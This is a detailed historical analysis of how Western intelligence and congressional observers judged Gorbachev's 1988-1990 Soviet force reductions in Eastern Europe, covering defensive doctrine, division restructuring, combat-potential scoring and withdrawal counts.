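Western analysts did not have these papers at the time, but they could see that Soviet troops were spending more time on defensive training. The CIA's estimate of February 1989 dated the increase to the late 1970s, well before Gorbachev took power and before the new doctrine. The agencies attributed much of it to NATO having become harder to beat.

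The Soviet General Staff had once expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear early and had planned to break through quickly. By the late 1970s it thought that each side's nuclear weapons might deter the other from using its own, and that the war could then be a long conventional one against an enemy with many cheap and effective antitank weapons. Soviet officers began to talk of "gnawing" through NATO's defenses instead of slicing through them. They also worried that NATO could now attack with less warning and catch Pact forces before they had mobilized.

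In peacetime the Soviet Union kept its divisions in Eastern Europe below full strength, and American agencies thought they would need at least two to three weeks to prepare for a sustained offensive. If war began before then, the divisions would have to defend while reinforcements assembled behind them. The army therefore needed to practice defense even if it still intended to win by attacking. An exercise covering the first ten days of such a war would consist mostly of defense, and an observer would see much the same thing whether the army meant to stop after repelling the enemy or to advance to the Rhine.

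For this reason, the agencies were cautious in their conclusion in February 1989. They wrote that the Soviets had increased defensive training "for a variety of reasons" and judged that the Soviets would remain committed to the offensive as their preferred way of fighting. Records that became available after the Cold War support this caution in one respect. They suggest that Soviet planners began turning toward defense in 1984 and 1985, before Gorbachev announced any change.

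The agencies' explanation meant that analysts could not infer Soviet intentions from more defensive training alone. The doctrine could still be genuine, because a general who came to prefer defense as NATO grew stronger would still be planning a more defensive war, and Gorbachev could build on a shift that his officers had begun for their own reasons.

### The war game at the Voroshilov Academy

On 9 August 1989 Soviet officers used a simulated student exercise to try to persuade a delegation from the House Armed Services Committee that their doctrine was defensive. The delegation watched it at the Voroshilov Academy in Moscow, which trained the most senior Soviet officers. Led by the committee's chairman, Les Aspin, the group had come to check on the withdrawals, which it found roughly on schedule in Eastern Europe. Karber and Warner, who had testified to the committee's panel that March,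 accompanied it. An officer of the American liaison mission had helped brief the group in West Berlin three days before the exercise.

House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989) includes Karber's reconstruction of the game, which had four steps:

1. Two forces of equal strength faced each other at the border. The Soviet side had one front, whose divisions each held about 30 kilometers. The attacker massed its troops on a few chosen sectors.
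2. The attacker broke through on its main line of advance, and the defenders could not contain it. They committed the reserves of the army under attack.
3. The attacker penetrated 75 kilometers. The front then sent in a tank army that it had been holding behind the first line, and struck the attacker in the flank.
4. The defenders surrounded the attacker's leading units and restored the prewar border.

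The Soviet briefer explained that if an enemy broke in, the defenders would first launch a counterstrike to destroy it and restore the border. If that failed, they would gather all the front's units for a more powerful blow, which he said one could call a counteroffensive. He acknowledged that some people might see no difference between this and the ability to mount an offensive. He said the difference was the aim, which was to regain lost ground, and that there were no plans for ground forces to cross state borders.

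The delegation was "unconvinced" and considered the reasons too obvious to spell out in its report. The most important is that the tank army in the third step could also have led an invasion. It had to concentrate, move quickly, break into the flank of an enemy force as strong as its own side and surround it, and an invading army needs the same skills. In Soyuz-83, Pact troops had advanced at about 27 kilometers a day. At that pace, a tank army could cover 75 kilometers in about three days, and only its orders, losses and supplies would keep it from going further.

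The assumption of equal forces was also a problem, because the Pact still had the larger forces in Europe in 1989. A plan that worked against an equal opponent would leave it with troops to spare. The officers had also chosen what to show, and a country with a secret plan to continue past the border could have staged the same game and stopped it at the same point.

The Soviet argument was still reasonable. An army that lost 75 kilometers of ground and could not counterattack would have to leave it in enemy hands, and few governments would accept that as a defense plan. NATO regarded its own doctrine as defensive while developing ways to strike deep behind Pact lines. The delegation had good reason to reject the game as proof of a defensive doctrine, but a Soviet general who sincerely held such a doctrine might well have shown it the same game.

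### What could have told the two apart

For most of a war game, an army that planned to stop at the border would look like one that planned to advance beyond it. The two would differ mainly in how their exercises ended and in which forces they kept ready for operations afterward.

| What an observer might look at | If the army means to stop at the border | If it means to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phase | It absorbs an attack | It may also absorb an attack |
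| Counteroffensive | It practices one | It practices one |
| Closed staff exercises | They end at the border | Some continue into NATO territory |
| Forces from the western Soviet Union | Enough to restore the line | Enough to carry the attack beyond the Rhine |
| Tanks and bridging units near the border | It can afford to reduce them | It needs to keep them |

The first two rows cover most of what Soviet officers showed foreigners, and that evidence hardly helps distinguish the two cases. The evidence in the third row could have been decisive, but NATO would have needed an agent or an intercepted message to learn how a closed exercise ended. A single exercise that stopped at the border would have proved little, but a run of them over several years, with no sign of staffs planning further advances, would have been much more persuasive. Vltava-89 ended with the front still fighting enemy troops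 inside its own defenses, which fits the doctrine, but it covered only the first part of a war and so could not show how its planners meant to finish it.

Reinforcements were harder to interpret than the table suggests. To carry an offensive beyond the Rhine, the General Staff would have needed additional fronts from the western Soviet Union to follow the first wave. But it would also have needed large reserves for a desperate defense of East Germany, and in the early weeks either plan would have sent troops west through Poland by rail.

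In the 1988 and 1989 exercises whose records are now available, Pact staffs no longer opened the war with an attack, and some were seriously trying to work out what the new rules allowed. This mattered to NATO, which feared a short-notice assault above all. But the exercises did not show that a Soviet army would halt at the border after winning the defensive battle.

The last row of the table was the easiest for outsiders to check, because they could count tanks and bridging units without knowing what Soviet generals intended. In April 1990 the agencies wrote that Soviet doctrine was becoming more defensive, based mainly on the cuts in Soviet forces and Moscow's proposals for an arms treaty. The CIA called those proposals one of the most convincing signs so far. If both sides carried them out, the Pact could no longer mount its old offensive across Western Europe with the forces it kept west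 of the Urals, even after fully mobilizing them.

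## How much did the new divisions lose in ability to attack?

Gorbachev had promised that the divisions staying in Eastern Europe would have an "unambiguously defensive" structure, but he had not described it. It took shape during 1989, as the Soviet army replaced tank regiments in those divisions with infantry regiments. Within a year, Western analysts could describe the change in some detail. They found it harder to say how much weaker the divisions had become, because that depended on how many infantry vehicles and guns they thought a tank was worth.

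### From tanks to infantry

A Soviet division did most of its fighting with four regiments. A tank division had three tank regiments and one motorized rifle regiment, and after the reorganization it had two of each. A motorized rifle division started with three motorized rifle regiments and one tank regiment, and exchanged the tank regiment for a fourth motorized rifle regiment. American agencies gave these figures for divisions in Eastern Europe in the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990):

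| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Tank division** | | |
| Tanks | 319 or 363 | 250 |
| Infantry vehicles | 251 | 340 to 432 |
| **Motorized rifle division** | | |
| Tanks | 260 or 277 | 155 |
| Infantry vehicles | 455 | 655 |

Tanks have two starting figures because the old divisions varied. Most tank divisions lost 69 tanks, or 22 percent, and most motorized rifle divisions lost 105, or 40 percent. Soviet spokesmen had said 20 and 40 percent, so they had described this part of their plans accurately.

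Some of the new infantry regiments came from the divisions that were leaving. When a tank division went home, the army kept its motorized rifle regiment in Eastern Europe, gave it to a division that was staying, and sent home one of that division's tank regiments instead. In August 1989 the House Armed Services Committee delegation visited the 69th Motorized Rifle Regiment in East Germany. Soviet officials said the regiment had already reorganized for defense. The delegation discovered that it had belonged to one of the tank divisions that had supposedly left.

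Soviet officers replied that it made little sense to ship an infantry regiment home and then bring it back. General Lobov, the Warsaw Pact's chief of staff, said they had to "start counting our money". The exchange removed more tanks than Gorbachev's version would have, since four tank regiments had about 375 tanks and a complete tank division had about 320. But it left behind infantry vehicles, antitank weapons and probably guns that the West had expected would leave.

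The army expanded its artillery battalions from 18 guns to 24, although General Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, had written in February 1989 that divisions would lose 30 to 35 percent of their tanks, artillery and river-crossing equipment. It also seemed to be adding a third battalion to the artillery regiments of tank divisions. If all three battalions reached 24 guns, they would have 72 in total, compared with 36 in the original two. Karber, the BDM consultant, had seen some evidence of this expansion before Gorbachev's speech, which suggests that the army was following an older plan.

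The tanks left faster than the infantry vehicles arrived. In November 1989 the CIA and its partner agencies estimated that Soviet forces in East Germany needed about 1,800 more armored troop carriers to complete the new structure, and only about 450 had arrived. The RAND analyst Warner and Karber both thought the conversion would take several years. A division halfway through the conversion would have given up its tanks before getting the vehicles meant to replace them, so for a time it could be weaker than it would be under either the old structure or the new one.

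### One converted regiment

Karber told the committee how a tank regiment compared with the motorized rifle regiment that replaced it. The new regiment rode in BMPs, tracked infantry fighting vehicles with a 73-millimeter gun.

| | Tank regiment | Motorized rifle regiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 94 | 31 | −63 |
| BMPs | 42 | 129 | +87 |
| 122-mm self-propelled howitzers | 18 | 18 | 0 |
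| 120-mm mortars | 6 | 18 | +12 |
| Troops | 1,575 | 2,225 | +650 |

The figure of 31 tanks was based on a Soviet statement that the army would shrink the regiment's tank battalion, which had 40 tanks. Without that cut, the loss would have been 54 tanks.

Karber's numbers fit the ones the agencies published six months later. Two tank regiments with 94 tanks each and two motorized rifle regiments with 31 each add up to 250, the total for the new tank division. In a motorized rifle division, replacing the tank regiment with another motorized rifle regiment accounts for 63 of the 105 tanks lost. The army took the rest from other parts of the division, probably including the tank battalions of the three motorized rifle regiments it already had.

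The number of soldiers rose by about 41 percent, which mattered mainly for defense. In *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, a RAND study of how small NATO's own army could safely become, Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989) thought that a force holding a continuous line could manage with many fewer tanks and guns but would still need a high density of combat troops. They also wanted that infantry to be mobile, so they warned against limiting its armored vehicles too tightly. The converted Soviet regiment was a step toward such a force, although the growth in artillery did not fit that model.

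### How many points is a tank worth?

To compare the old divisions with the new, analysts needed some way of adding up tanks, BMPs and howitzers. The Soviet General Staff had one, which it called combat potential, and the CIA had obtained its secret tables in 1977. In CIA's *Preliminary Exploitation of a Soviet Document* (1977), analysts guessed that staff officers used the tables to score war games. As far as the analysts could tell, the method worked like this:

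1. Give the T-55, an older medium tank, a value of 1.00.
2. Give every other weapon a value relative to the T-55.
3. Multiply the number of each major weapon in a division by its value, and add up the results.
4. Divide the total by the score of a standard motorized rifle division, about 651 points.

A division with 842 points therefore counted as 1.29 standard divisions. CIA's *Combat Potentials of the Armament and Combat Equipment of the Ground Forces* (1980) lists values for individual weapons, including 1.50 for the T-64A and T-72 tanks, 1.80 for the T-80, 0.80 for the BMP-1, 0.81 for a 122-millimeter self-propelled howitzer and 0.10 for the BTR, a lightly armed troop carrier. A CIA source learned that General Staff officers had calculated the values by computer and were still using them in 1980, but the source could not find out what went into the equations.

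The CIA's analysts inferred that firepower counted most, then a weapon's chance of surviving, then its mobility. Training and manning levels apparently did not count, so the 650 extra soldiers in Karber's regiment would have counted only through the weapons they carried.

Some Soviet officers doubted this kind of arithmetic. One, in an article that the CIA (1976) circulated, accepted comparisons between types of tank but thought it extremely difficult to find a common standard for a mortar and an antitank missile. Colonel Shaerbakov (1976), commenting on another article about the balance of forces, called such coefficients progressive but objected to equating different arms, because the conditions of battle decide which is most important. The CIA analysts also found the scores least misleading within one category of weapon. Gorbachev's reorganization replaced tanks with infantry vehicles,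 so scoring it required comparisons between categories, where the method was weakest.

Karber's regiment shows how much depends on the value of a tank. It gained 87 BMPs and lost 63 tanks, or about 1.4 BMPs for each tank. Anyone who thinks a tank is worth more than that will find the regiment weaker, and anyone who thinks it is worth less will find it stronger. Here are the results using the Soviet value of 0.80 for a BMP and counting only tanks and BMPs:

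| Value of one tank | Tank regiment | Motorized rifle regiment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (T-55) | 128 | 134 | +5% |
| 1.50 (T-64A or T-72) | 175 | 150 | −14% |
| 1.80 (T-80) | 203 | 159 | −22% |
| 3.00 (T-64A, doubled) | 316 | 196 | −38% |

The last row arbitrarily doubles the value of tanks, to reflect the view that they are worth much more in attack than in the Soviet tables. The same regiment, with the same vehicles, can come out slightly stronger or more than a third weaker depending on the values used.

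The new regiment also gained 12 mortars, 18 shoulder-fired antiaircraft missiles and about 70 antitank grenade launchers. By the Soviet values for similar models, these weapons add roughly 19 points, which would cancel most of the 25-point loss in the T-64A row. But few people would expect grenade launchers to make up for lost tanks in an advance across West Germany.

The CIA's analysts thought the BMP scored eight times as high as the BTR largely because it carried an antitank missile. Such missiles can help an attacker, but they are most useful against advancing tanks. A total that counts them in full therefore probably understates how much attacking power the regiment lost.

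The CIA's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977) scored each unit separately for attack and defense, relative to a US armored division. For a general comparison, analysts averaged the two scores and found a Pact advantage of 1.92 to 1 in division equivalents. Soviet scores gave a similar ratio, 1.86 to 1. The two methods agreed much less about individual divisions. A Soviet tank division was worth 0.64 of a US armored division on the American scale, but 0.85 when the CIA converted the Soviet scores. Agreement on the overall balance therefore did not guarantee a reliable score for a single reorganized division.

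### What the estimates came to

Warner and Karber gave their estimates to the House committee in September 1989. Warner used a score called DEF, which Davis and colleagues defined by comparing a force's equipment with that of a typical heavy NATO division. He calculated that the Soviet ground forces left in Eastern Europe would have 20 to 25 percent less combat potential than the force of December 1988. Karber estimated the fall at 10 to 20 percent. By the DEF method, the fall in offensive capability was about 30 percent.

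Warner and Karber attributed the gap between their estimates to their different scoring systems and to their forecasts of how many BMPs would arrive, which were about 1,800 for Warner and about 2,500 for Karber. Warner also assumed that the army would not expand its artillery, although it already seemed to be doing so. Because the DEF score rated modern self-propelled guns almost as highly as tanks, this assumption probably made his estimate of the loss too high.

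In a tank division that lost 69 T-64s and gained 36 heavy self-propelled howitzers, the howitzers would offset about 30 percent of the loss on the Soviet scale. They would offset about half if a gun were worth nearly as much as a tank.

All three estimates cover the whole Soviet force in Eastern Europe, including the six divisions that were leaving. Going from 30 divisions to 24 would by itself have cut the total by 20 percent. If every division counted equally and other units shrank in proportion, the estimates imply rather little change in the average division that stayed:

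| Estimate | Whole force in Eastern Europe | Average remaining division |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, all uses | 20 to 25% lower | Unchanged to 6% lower |
| Karber, all uses | 10 to 20% lower | Unchanged to 12% higher |
| DEF, attack only | About 30% lower | About 12% lower |

This rough arithmetic helps explain why the argument over restructuring continued even though everyone accepted that the total was falling. By a general score, the new division was about as strong as the old one. It looked clearly weaker only when analysts gave extra weight to what an attacker needs.

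In Karber's most pessimistic case, the Soviet force returned to its mid-1988 level by expanding its artillery and giving BMPs to every infantry regiment still using BTRs. Each reorganized motorized rifle division in Eastern Europe had two such regiments. On the Soviet scale, re-equipping one would add nearly 90 points, the equivalent of 59 T-64 tanks. The infantry would be better armed, but the tanks would be more useful to a general who needed to break through and keep moving.

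These percentages also depend on the baseline. The Soviet army had been modernizing, and the committee reported that its forces in Eastern Europe could have become 30 percent stronger without Gorbachev's cuts. Comparing the new force with that forecast would show a larger loss than comparing it with the army of 1988. The forecast was the more useful baseline for NATO planners deciding what to buy, but it could mislead analysts judging what Soviet troops could do in 1990, because the loss would include tanks the army had never received.

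The National Intelligence Council did its own Soviet-style calculation for the forces in East Germany. It found that the 1991 force would have less combat potential than the 1988 force, even after some modernization. Tanks would provide less than 40 percent of the 1991 force's offensive potential, compared with over half without the cuts.

### Could the new divisions still attack?

Warner had calculated a larger loss than Karber but still did not think the new structure was defensive. He told the committee that the reorganized divisions would be "equally capable" of modern offensive and defensive operations. He argued that NATO's front line had so many antitank weapons that tanks advancing alone would suffer badly. Infantry on foot, working with tanks and massed artillery, could open a gap for the remaining tank divisions to rush through. The same troops could also hold ground against a counterattack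 or protect the flanks of an advance.

In October 1989 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency described the emerging Soviet force as "optimized for defense" but still able to mount smaller offensives. They accepted that BMP infantry fighting vehicles were effective in combat, but judged that even a large addition of well-equipped infantry would not fully replace the lost tanks. By April 1990 the agencies thought the motorized rifle divisions were well suited to defense but not organized for large attacks or counterattacks. They judged that the tank divisions had become better at holding ground but kept "substantial offensive punch".

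The agencies had good reason to give less weight to the scores, which stay the same however a division's tanks are grouped. In November 1989 they wrote that the divisions' capabilities would change more than their combat potential, partly because the new organization made it harder to concentrate tanks. A tank regiment put 94 tanks under one commander who had trained with them. The new motorized rifle division had 155 tanks, but at least 124 of them were split evenly among four infantry regiments, 31 to each. To mass tanks, a general would have to take tank battalions away from those regiments and make them work together.

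The change looks larger if one counts tank regiments, the units built to use tanks in a mass. The agencies expected seven tank divisions and eight motorized rifle divisions to remain in East Germany after four tank divisions left. The original 11 tank and eight motorized rifle divisions would have had 41 tank regiments under the old structure. The 15 remaining divisions would have 14 under the new one. Soviet forces in East Germany were therefore losing roughly two-thirds of their tank regiments, while the Soviet army was giving up about half of its tanks in Eastern Europe.

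Soviet officers made this argument themselves, sometimes with irritation. Colonel General Chervov of the General Staff told the House Armed Services Committee delegation that there would be no more "tank fists". He had an interest in saying so, but American specialists also thought that tanks were critical for making and exploiting a breakthrough. A division's total score in the Soviet tables can miss this. In the CIA's copy, a motorized rifle division with T-64As, BMPs and self-propelled artillery had 842 points, while a tank division with T-64As and BMPs had only 793, even though the Soviets needed tank divisions to break through and drive deep.

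Warner and the agencies were partly answering different questions. Warner was right that a reorganized division could attack, and against dense antitank defenses it might well open a gap better than the old one. But an invasion of Western Europe also required large tank units to advance through the gap and keep going, and the Soviets now had far fewer of those near the border. "Unambiguously defensive" was an exaggeration. The agencies' description of a force better suited to defense, with some ability to attack, fits the evidence best.

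Their description applied mainly to Eastern Europe. At the end of 1989 the army was probably reorganizing about two-thirds of its 27 divisions there, but no more than four inside the Soviet Union. A reorganized motorized rifle division in the Soviet Union lost only 65 tanks. The army had many tank-heavy units behind the ones NATO was watching most closely.

### Would the army have done this anyway?

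Christopher Donnelly, a British specialist on the Soviet military, and other Western experts believed that the Soviet army would have reorganized this way even without Gorbachev. In their view, NATO's antitank weapons had made large tank formations too vulnerable, and a sensible general would want fewer tanks and more infantry, artillery and antitank weapons. If they were right, the new divisions might have been better suited to the old war plan, so their structure was poor evidence of a defensive doctrine.

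A good deal of evidence supported this. Between the late 1970s and the end of 1984, the Soviet army restructured 36 active divisions, making them larger and better at combining infantry, tanks and artillery. The CIA and its partner agencies also wrote in February 1989 that the move toward combined-arms formations had begun before Gorbachev's cuts.

But an army can also improve its balance by adding infantry and guns instead of removing tanks. The House Armed Services Committee made this objection and noted that Soviet tank production had remained high until at least early 1989. *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe* (Kim Holmes, 1989), testimony from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, put that year's first-quarter output at an annual rate of over 3,500 tanks. If the General Staff had decided by itself that it had too many tanks, it would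 have had little reason to keep ordering them at that rate.

Production figures are not conclusive, because the army could use new tanks to replace old ones, and factories were probably working to plans made years earlier. The agencies had more direct evidence, and wrote in October 1989 that Soviet planners had recognized the growing vulnerability of heavy tank forces well before Gorbachev's speech, but changed their plans to expand those forces only after it. Donnelly's argument explains why the new divisions had so much infantry and artillery, but it does much less to explain why they had so few tanks.

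## Were the promised tanks, bridging units and air assault units withdrawn?

Outsiders could find out whether a division's tanks had left East Germany more easily than they could see how it planned to fight. By January 1990 the Soviet army had withdrawn about half of the tanks, half of the air assault units and two of the seven assault crossing units that Gorbachev had promised to remove from Eastern Europe. It had left behind infantry and guns that Soviet officials had said would go, and it was not destroying the tanks it withdrew.

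### What an attacker needs and a defender can spare

On 3 November 1988, five weeks before his UN speech, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union kept a powerful armored force in East Germany, "plus pontoon forces", the troops who lay floating bridges. He asked how anyone could believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive with those forces in place. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded the meeting in *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary Transcript of Politburo Conversation* (1988). Gorbachev wanted his colleagues to accept large cuts, so he may have exaggerated, but he had no foreign audience to impress. Carlucci had made the same objection in public that summer.

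An army invading West Germany would have had to cross the Weser and later the Rhine, probably after NATO's engineers had blown up the bridges. Air assault troops would have taken the far bank first, so that bridging units could get tanks across before NATO brought up its reserves. Without these units, the tanks would have had to wait at the river, making them easy targets and slowing an attack that depended on speed.

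A defender can use rivers as obstacles and loses much less than an attacker by sending bridging and air assault units home. Soviet defenders would still have had uses for them. NATO aircraft could have destroyed the Oder bridges that Soviet reinforcements needed to reach East Germany, and a counterattack to restore the border might have had to cross the Elbe. Air assault troops can also move quickly to block a breakthrough. But an army that planned only for these tasks could manage with fewer specialist units and keep many of them further back.

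Withdrawing a river-crossing unit was better evidence of intent than withdrawing a tank battalion. A general would be reluctant to lose tanks whether he planned to attack or defend, but losing crossing units would seriously hamper only an attack.

The negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited a smaller type of bridge for similar reasons. An armored vehicle carries this bridge and lays it across a stream or gully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that these bridges speed up large offensives and that the limit was meant to reduce the potential for surprise attack.

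### The count in Eastern Europe

Gorbachev had set the end of 1990 as his deadline. CIA papers give the American count at two points along the way:

| Eastern Europe | Promised | Withdrawn by 1 September 1989 | Withdrawn by 1 January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 |
| Tanks | 5,300 | 2,700 to 2,800 (51 to 53%) | 2,600 to 2,775 |
| Air assault units | 8 | 4 (50%) | 4 |
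| Assault crossing units | 7 | 2 (29%) | 2 |
| Combat aircraft | 260 to 321 | 180 (56 to 69%) | about 60% |

The September count comes from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989). The paper describes the withdrawal as roughly halfway through its allotted period, but only about nine of the 24 months had passed since the speech, so the army was ahead of schedule on tanks and divisions. It then made no visible progress in Eastern Europe for four months. The slightly lower tank figure for January probably reflects a revised estimate, since nobody reported tanks returning.

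The Soviet defense minister, Yazov, had planned for this pause, though it could have worried a Western observer. The CPSU Politburo's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988) records that, at a meeting on 27 and 28 December 1988, he proposed withdrawing three divisions in the first year and three in the second. The army was on that schedule on 1 January 1990.

The withdrawal of crossing units lagged, and the count may have overstated its progress. In a footnote, the CIA and its partners wrote that some equipment from the withdrawn crossing battalions had apparently gone to units that were staying in East Germany. If a battalion leaves but its ferries go to a neighboring unit, the number of crossing units falls but the army can still cross rivers. The agencies did not say how much equipment was transferred, so "two of seven" is best read as an upper limit on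 how much crossing capability had left by then.

The air assault figure was probably too low. Besides the four battalions that had left, an air assault brigade at Cottbus, in East Germany, was withdrawing. The agencies thought the army had probably removed the brigade from its force structure there.

These percentages also assume, as American analysts did, that Gorbachev promised to withdraw all fifteen units. In *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, he spoke only of "assault landing formations and units" and "assault river-crossing forces", and in April 1990 the analysts themselves wrote that "some" such units would be withdrawn. If he had meant four crossing units, the army would have withdrawn half of them.

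Soviet and American counts agreed fairly well on tanks. By August 1989, Soviet officials claimed that 2,700 to 3,100 had left, though some of their totals probably included withdrawals from Mongolia. For aircraft, the American estimate was higher than the Soviet claim of 120 to 162. The two sides differed most on artillery. Soviet spokesmen said 690 to 700 guns had returned from abroad, but American analysts could identify only 36 pieces leaving Eastern Europe, all of them rocket launchers seen on railcars. The Soviet figure probably also included withdrawals from Mongolia, which may explain part of the gap. The American agencies gave no count for troops, who are much harder to identify on a train than tanks.

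### Slower progress in the wider zone

The army had made less progress across the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone as a whole:

| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | Promised | Removed by 1 September 1989 | Removed by 1 January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,600 (16%) | 3,260 (33%) |
| Artillery systems | 8,500 | 1,400 (16%) | 2,120 (25%) |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | 530 (66%) | 580 (73%) |

By September the army had taken at least 2,700 tanks out of Eastern Europe but had removed only 1,600 from the larger zone that included it. Most of the tanks from Eastern Europe were T-64s, which American analysts then found in units or at bases inside the Soviet Union. These were still within the zone, so moving them had not reduced its total. The 1,600 were different tanks, mostly T-10s, T-54s and T-55s, from divisions and corps that were closing down in the western Soviet Union. The analysts could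 not account for most of these older tanks after they left their units.

Tank removals sped up in the autumn. The army removed another 1,660 tanks from the zone between September and January, or about 415 a month. It would have needed to remove about 560 a month throughout 1990 to reach 10,000 on time. In April 1990, the American agencies thought the army would probably finish on schedule.

Soviet officials said very little about cuts on their own territory. In December 1988 a General Staff spokesman announced that foreign observers and journalists could watch troops leave Eastern Europe, the Los Angeles Times reported. That same week, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze complained to the CPSU Politburo that the Defense Ministry wanted openness only for withdrawals from allied territory and would apparently allow none for reductions at home. He thought this was a mistake because opponents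 would use it to suggest that Moscow was not fully keeping its promises.

The following summer, the House Armed Services Committee delegation could not establish how far the reductions west of the Urals had gone, and it had no Soviet figures to test. Karber, the defense consultant, could account for the removal of no more than 10 percent of the 8,500 artillery systems. American intelligence put the figure somewhat higher, but both estimates were far below the count for Eastern Europe. Western analysts therefore had much better evidence about the troops closest to NATO than about the reserves those troops would have needed for a long offensive.

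### From six divisions to a full withdrawal

Communist governments in Eastern Europe lost power in late 1989, and by March 1990 Moscow had agreed to remove all its forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991. The CIA and its partners calculated that at least 11 divisions would leave Eastern Europe, rather than the six Gorbachev had announced.

The largest force was still in East Germany. The Federation of American Scientists' *The European Context* puts it at 17 divisions and 363,700 troops on 1 October 1990, two days before German unification. Before the cuts it had 19 tank and motorized rifle divisions, four of which were due to leave by the end of 1990. If the 17 were all tank and motorized rifle divisions, only the two that left in 1989 had gone, and the withdrawal was behind schedule with three months remaining. Any delay soon mattered little, because the Soviet Union and then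 Russia withdrew the entire force by 1994.

The full withdrawal is poor evidence that Gorbachev's original promise was sincere, since by then the Soviet army no longer had friendly governments to host it. Gorbachev had warned in the November 1988 meeting that Chernyaev recorded that if conditions in the allied countries grew worse, "we won't be leaving voluntarily, we'll be driven out". The three divisions that left in 1989 are better evidence, because they left before anyone could force them to.

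### What stayed behind at Wünsdorf

During the winter after Gorbachev's speech, Soviet spokesmen said that the six tank divisions would leave in their entirety, with all their equipment.

The 69th Motorized Rifle Regiment, whose transfer revealed the exchange of regiments, was stationed at Wünsdorf, south of Berlin. The House Armed Services Committee delegation that went there on 7 August 1989 was the first American congressional delegation to visit a Soviet unit in Eastern Europe. By then the regiment belonged to the 35th Guards Motorized Rifle Division, but it had come from the 32nd Guards Tank Division, which the Soviets had officially withdrawn.

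American intelligence had a more detailed picture of what had left with the 32nd and with the other tank division withdrawn from East Germany that year, the 25th:

| Left East Germany | Mostly stayed in East Germany |
|---|---|
| All the tanks | Motorized rifle troops |
| Air defense regiments | Artillery |
| Reconnaissance battalions | |
| Multiple rocket launcher battalions | |

The withdrawn division from Hungary may have left more completely, but analysts had found only its tanks at bases in the Soviet Union.

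The same thing was happening to six independent tank regiments, which did not belong to any division. Soviet spokesmen said these regiments would leave too, but Karber told the committee that the spokesmen had not mentioned the independent motorized rifle regiments that would replace them. The delegation concluded that it was more accurate to describe the withdrawal of six divisions as a withdrawal of 24 tank regiments without their infantry vehicles and much of their other equipment.

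An analyst who counted only divisions would have missed that the exchange of regiments took extra tanks out of Eastern Europe but left soldiers and guns there.

### What would happen to the tanks?

The Heritage Foundation, in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, asked whether the tanks would "simply be restationed in the rear", put in storage or destroyed. Soviet officials gave many answers over the next seven months. The National Intelligence Council kept a list, from which these are taken:

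| Date | Official | What would happen to the tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1988 | General Lebedev, General Staff | The army would scrap much of the divisions' equipment, including the latest tanks |
| 16 January 1989 | Marshal Akhromeyev | It would destroy all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe |
| 18 January | Gorbachev | It would destroy half of the 10,000 tanks and convert half to civilian use |
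| 17 April | General Snetkov, commander in East Germany | Tanks would go beyond the Urals, some to storage and some for conversion |
| 5 May | General Fursin, Snetkov's chief of staff | 1,000 tanks were already beyond the Urals and would become bulldozers |
| 12 May | General Chervov, General Staff | The army would destroy 5,000 and use 5,000 for towing or as targets |
| 19 May | General Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff | It reserved the option to keep equipment from Eastern Europe |
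| 3 July | Defense Minister Yazov | Some tanks were going to units in the Soviet Union and some to storage, while the army destroyed old ones |
| 3 July | General Krivosheyev, General Staff | It would scrap 5,000 heavy tanks such as T-10s in 1989 and convert 2,000 other tanks |

In January, Akhromeyev was talking about the tanks that NATO could see across the border, but by July Yazov and Krivosheyev were talking about destroying old tanks, some of which had sat in Soviet depots for years. This way, the army could reach the total of 10,000 and keep every T-64 it had brought home. Gorbachev's statement of 18 January allowed this, because he had promised to destroy or convert 10,000 tanks without saying which ones.

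The American agencies judged in October that virtually all the tanks Moscow destroyed would be older models from inside the Soviet Union. The T-64s from Eastern Europe were replacing T-10s, T-54s and T-55s in depots and in units with only a small peacetime staff. The army was also keeping its best tanks at the front, and the force in East Germany would have only T-80s once the withdrawal was complete. The withdrawals made the forces facing NATO smaller and gave some of the reserves behind them better tanks.

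Very little of the promised destruction was visible. A Soviet general said in May that a steelworks at Chelyabinsk was already melting down tanks, but in October the House Armed Services Committee reported no sign that large-scale destruction or conversion had begun.

### Deception or a reluctant General Staff?

The delegation considered two explanations for the misleading statements. Soviet officers might have been deceiving the West to get as much good publicity from the withdrawals as they could. Several experts traveling with the delegation thought instead that the General Staff was softening cuts that Gorbachev had forced on it. Akhromeyev had opposed unilateral reductions throughout 1988. Once he lost that argument, the General Staff had an obvious reason to meet the numerical targets while losing as little fighting strength as possible.

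American intelligence also preferred a fairly innocent explanation. The National Intelligence Council thought that the differences between Soviet words and practice "probably" reflected adjustments the General Staff made as the programs developed. It also thought that Moscow would not endanger a conventional forces treaty for small military advantages that the West would almost certainly discover quickly.

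Minutes that became available after the Cold War show that this was wrong about the regiments. Three weeks after the UN speech, Yazov told the CPSU Politburo that the tank divisions contained motorized regiments and that "we intend to preserve these motorized regiments". He would take tank regiments from the remaining divisions so that more tanks could leave. He then asked whether the army should "really reveal the entire structure" just for the sake of more openness. So the plan that the congressmen uncovered at Wünsdorf in August already existed in December, before the army began withdrawing.

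Yazov also knew about it when he discussed the six divisions in *Izvestiya* on 28 February 1989. According to the House Armed Services Committee, he said the army was disbanding them, repeated the word for emphasis, and added that they were "not deployed elsewhere". This was technically defensible, since a division ceases to exist when its regiments join other divisions. But he must have known that foreign readers would think he meant the troops were leaving.

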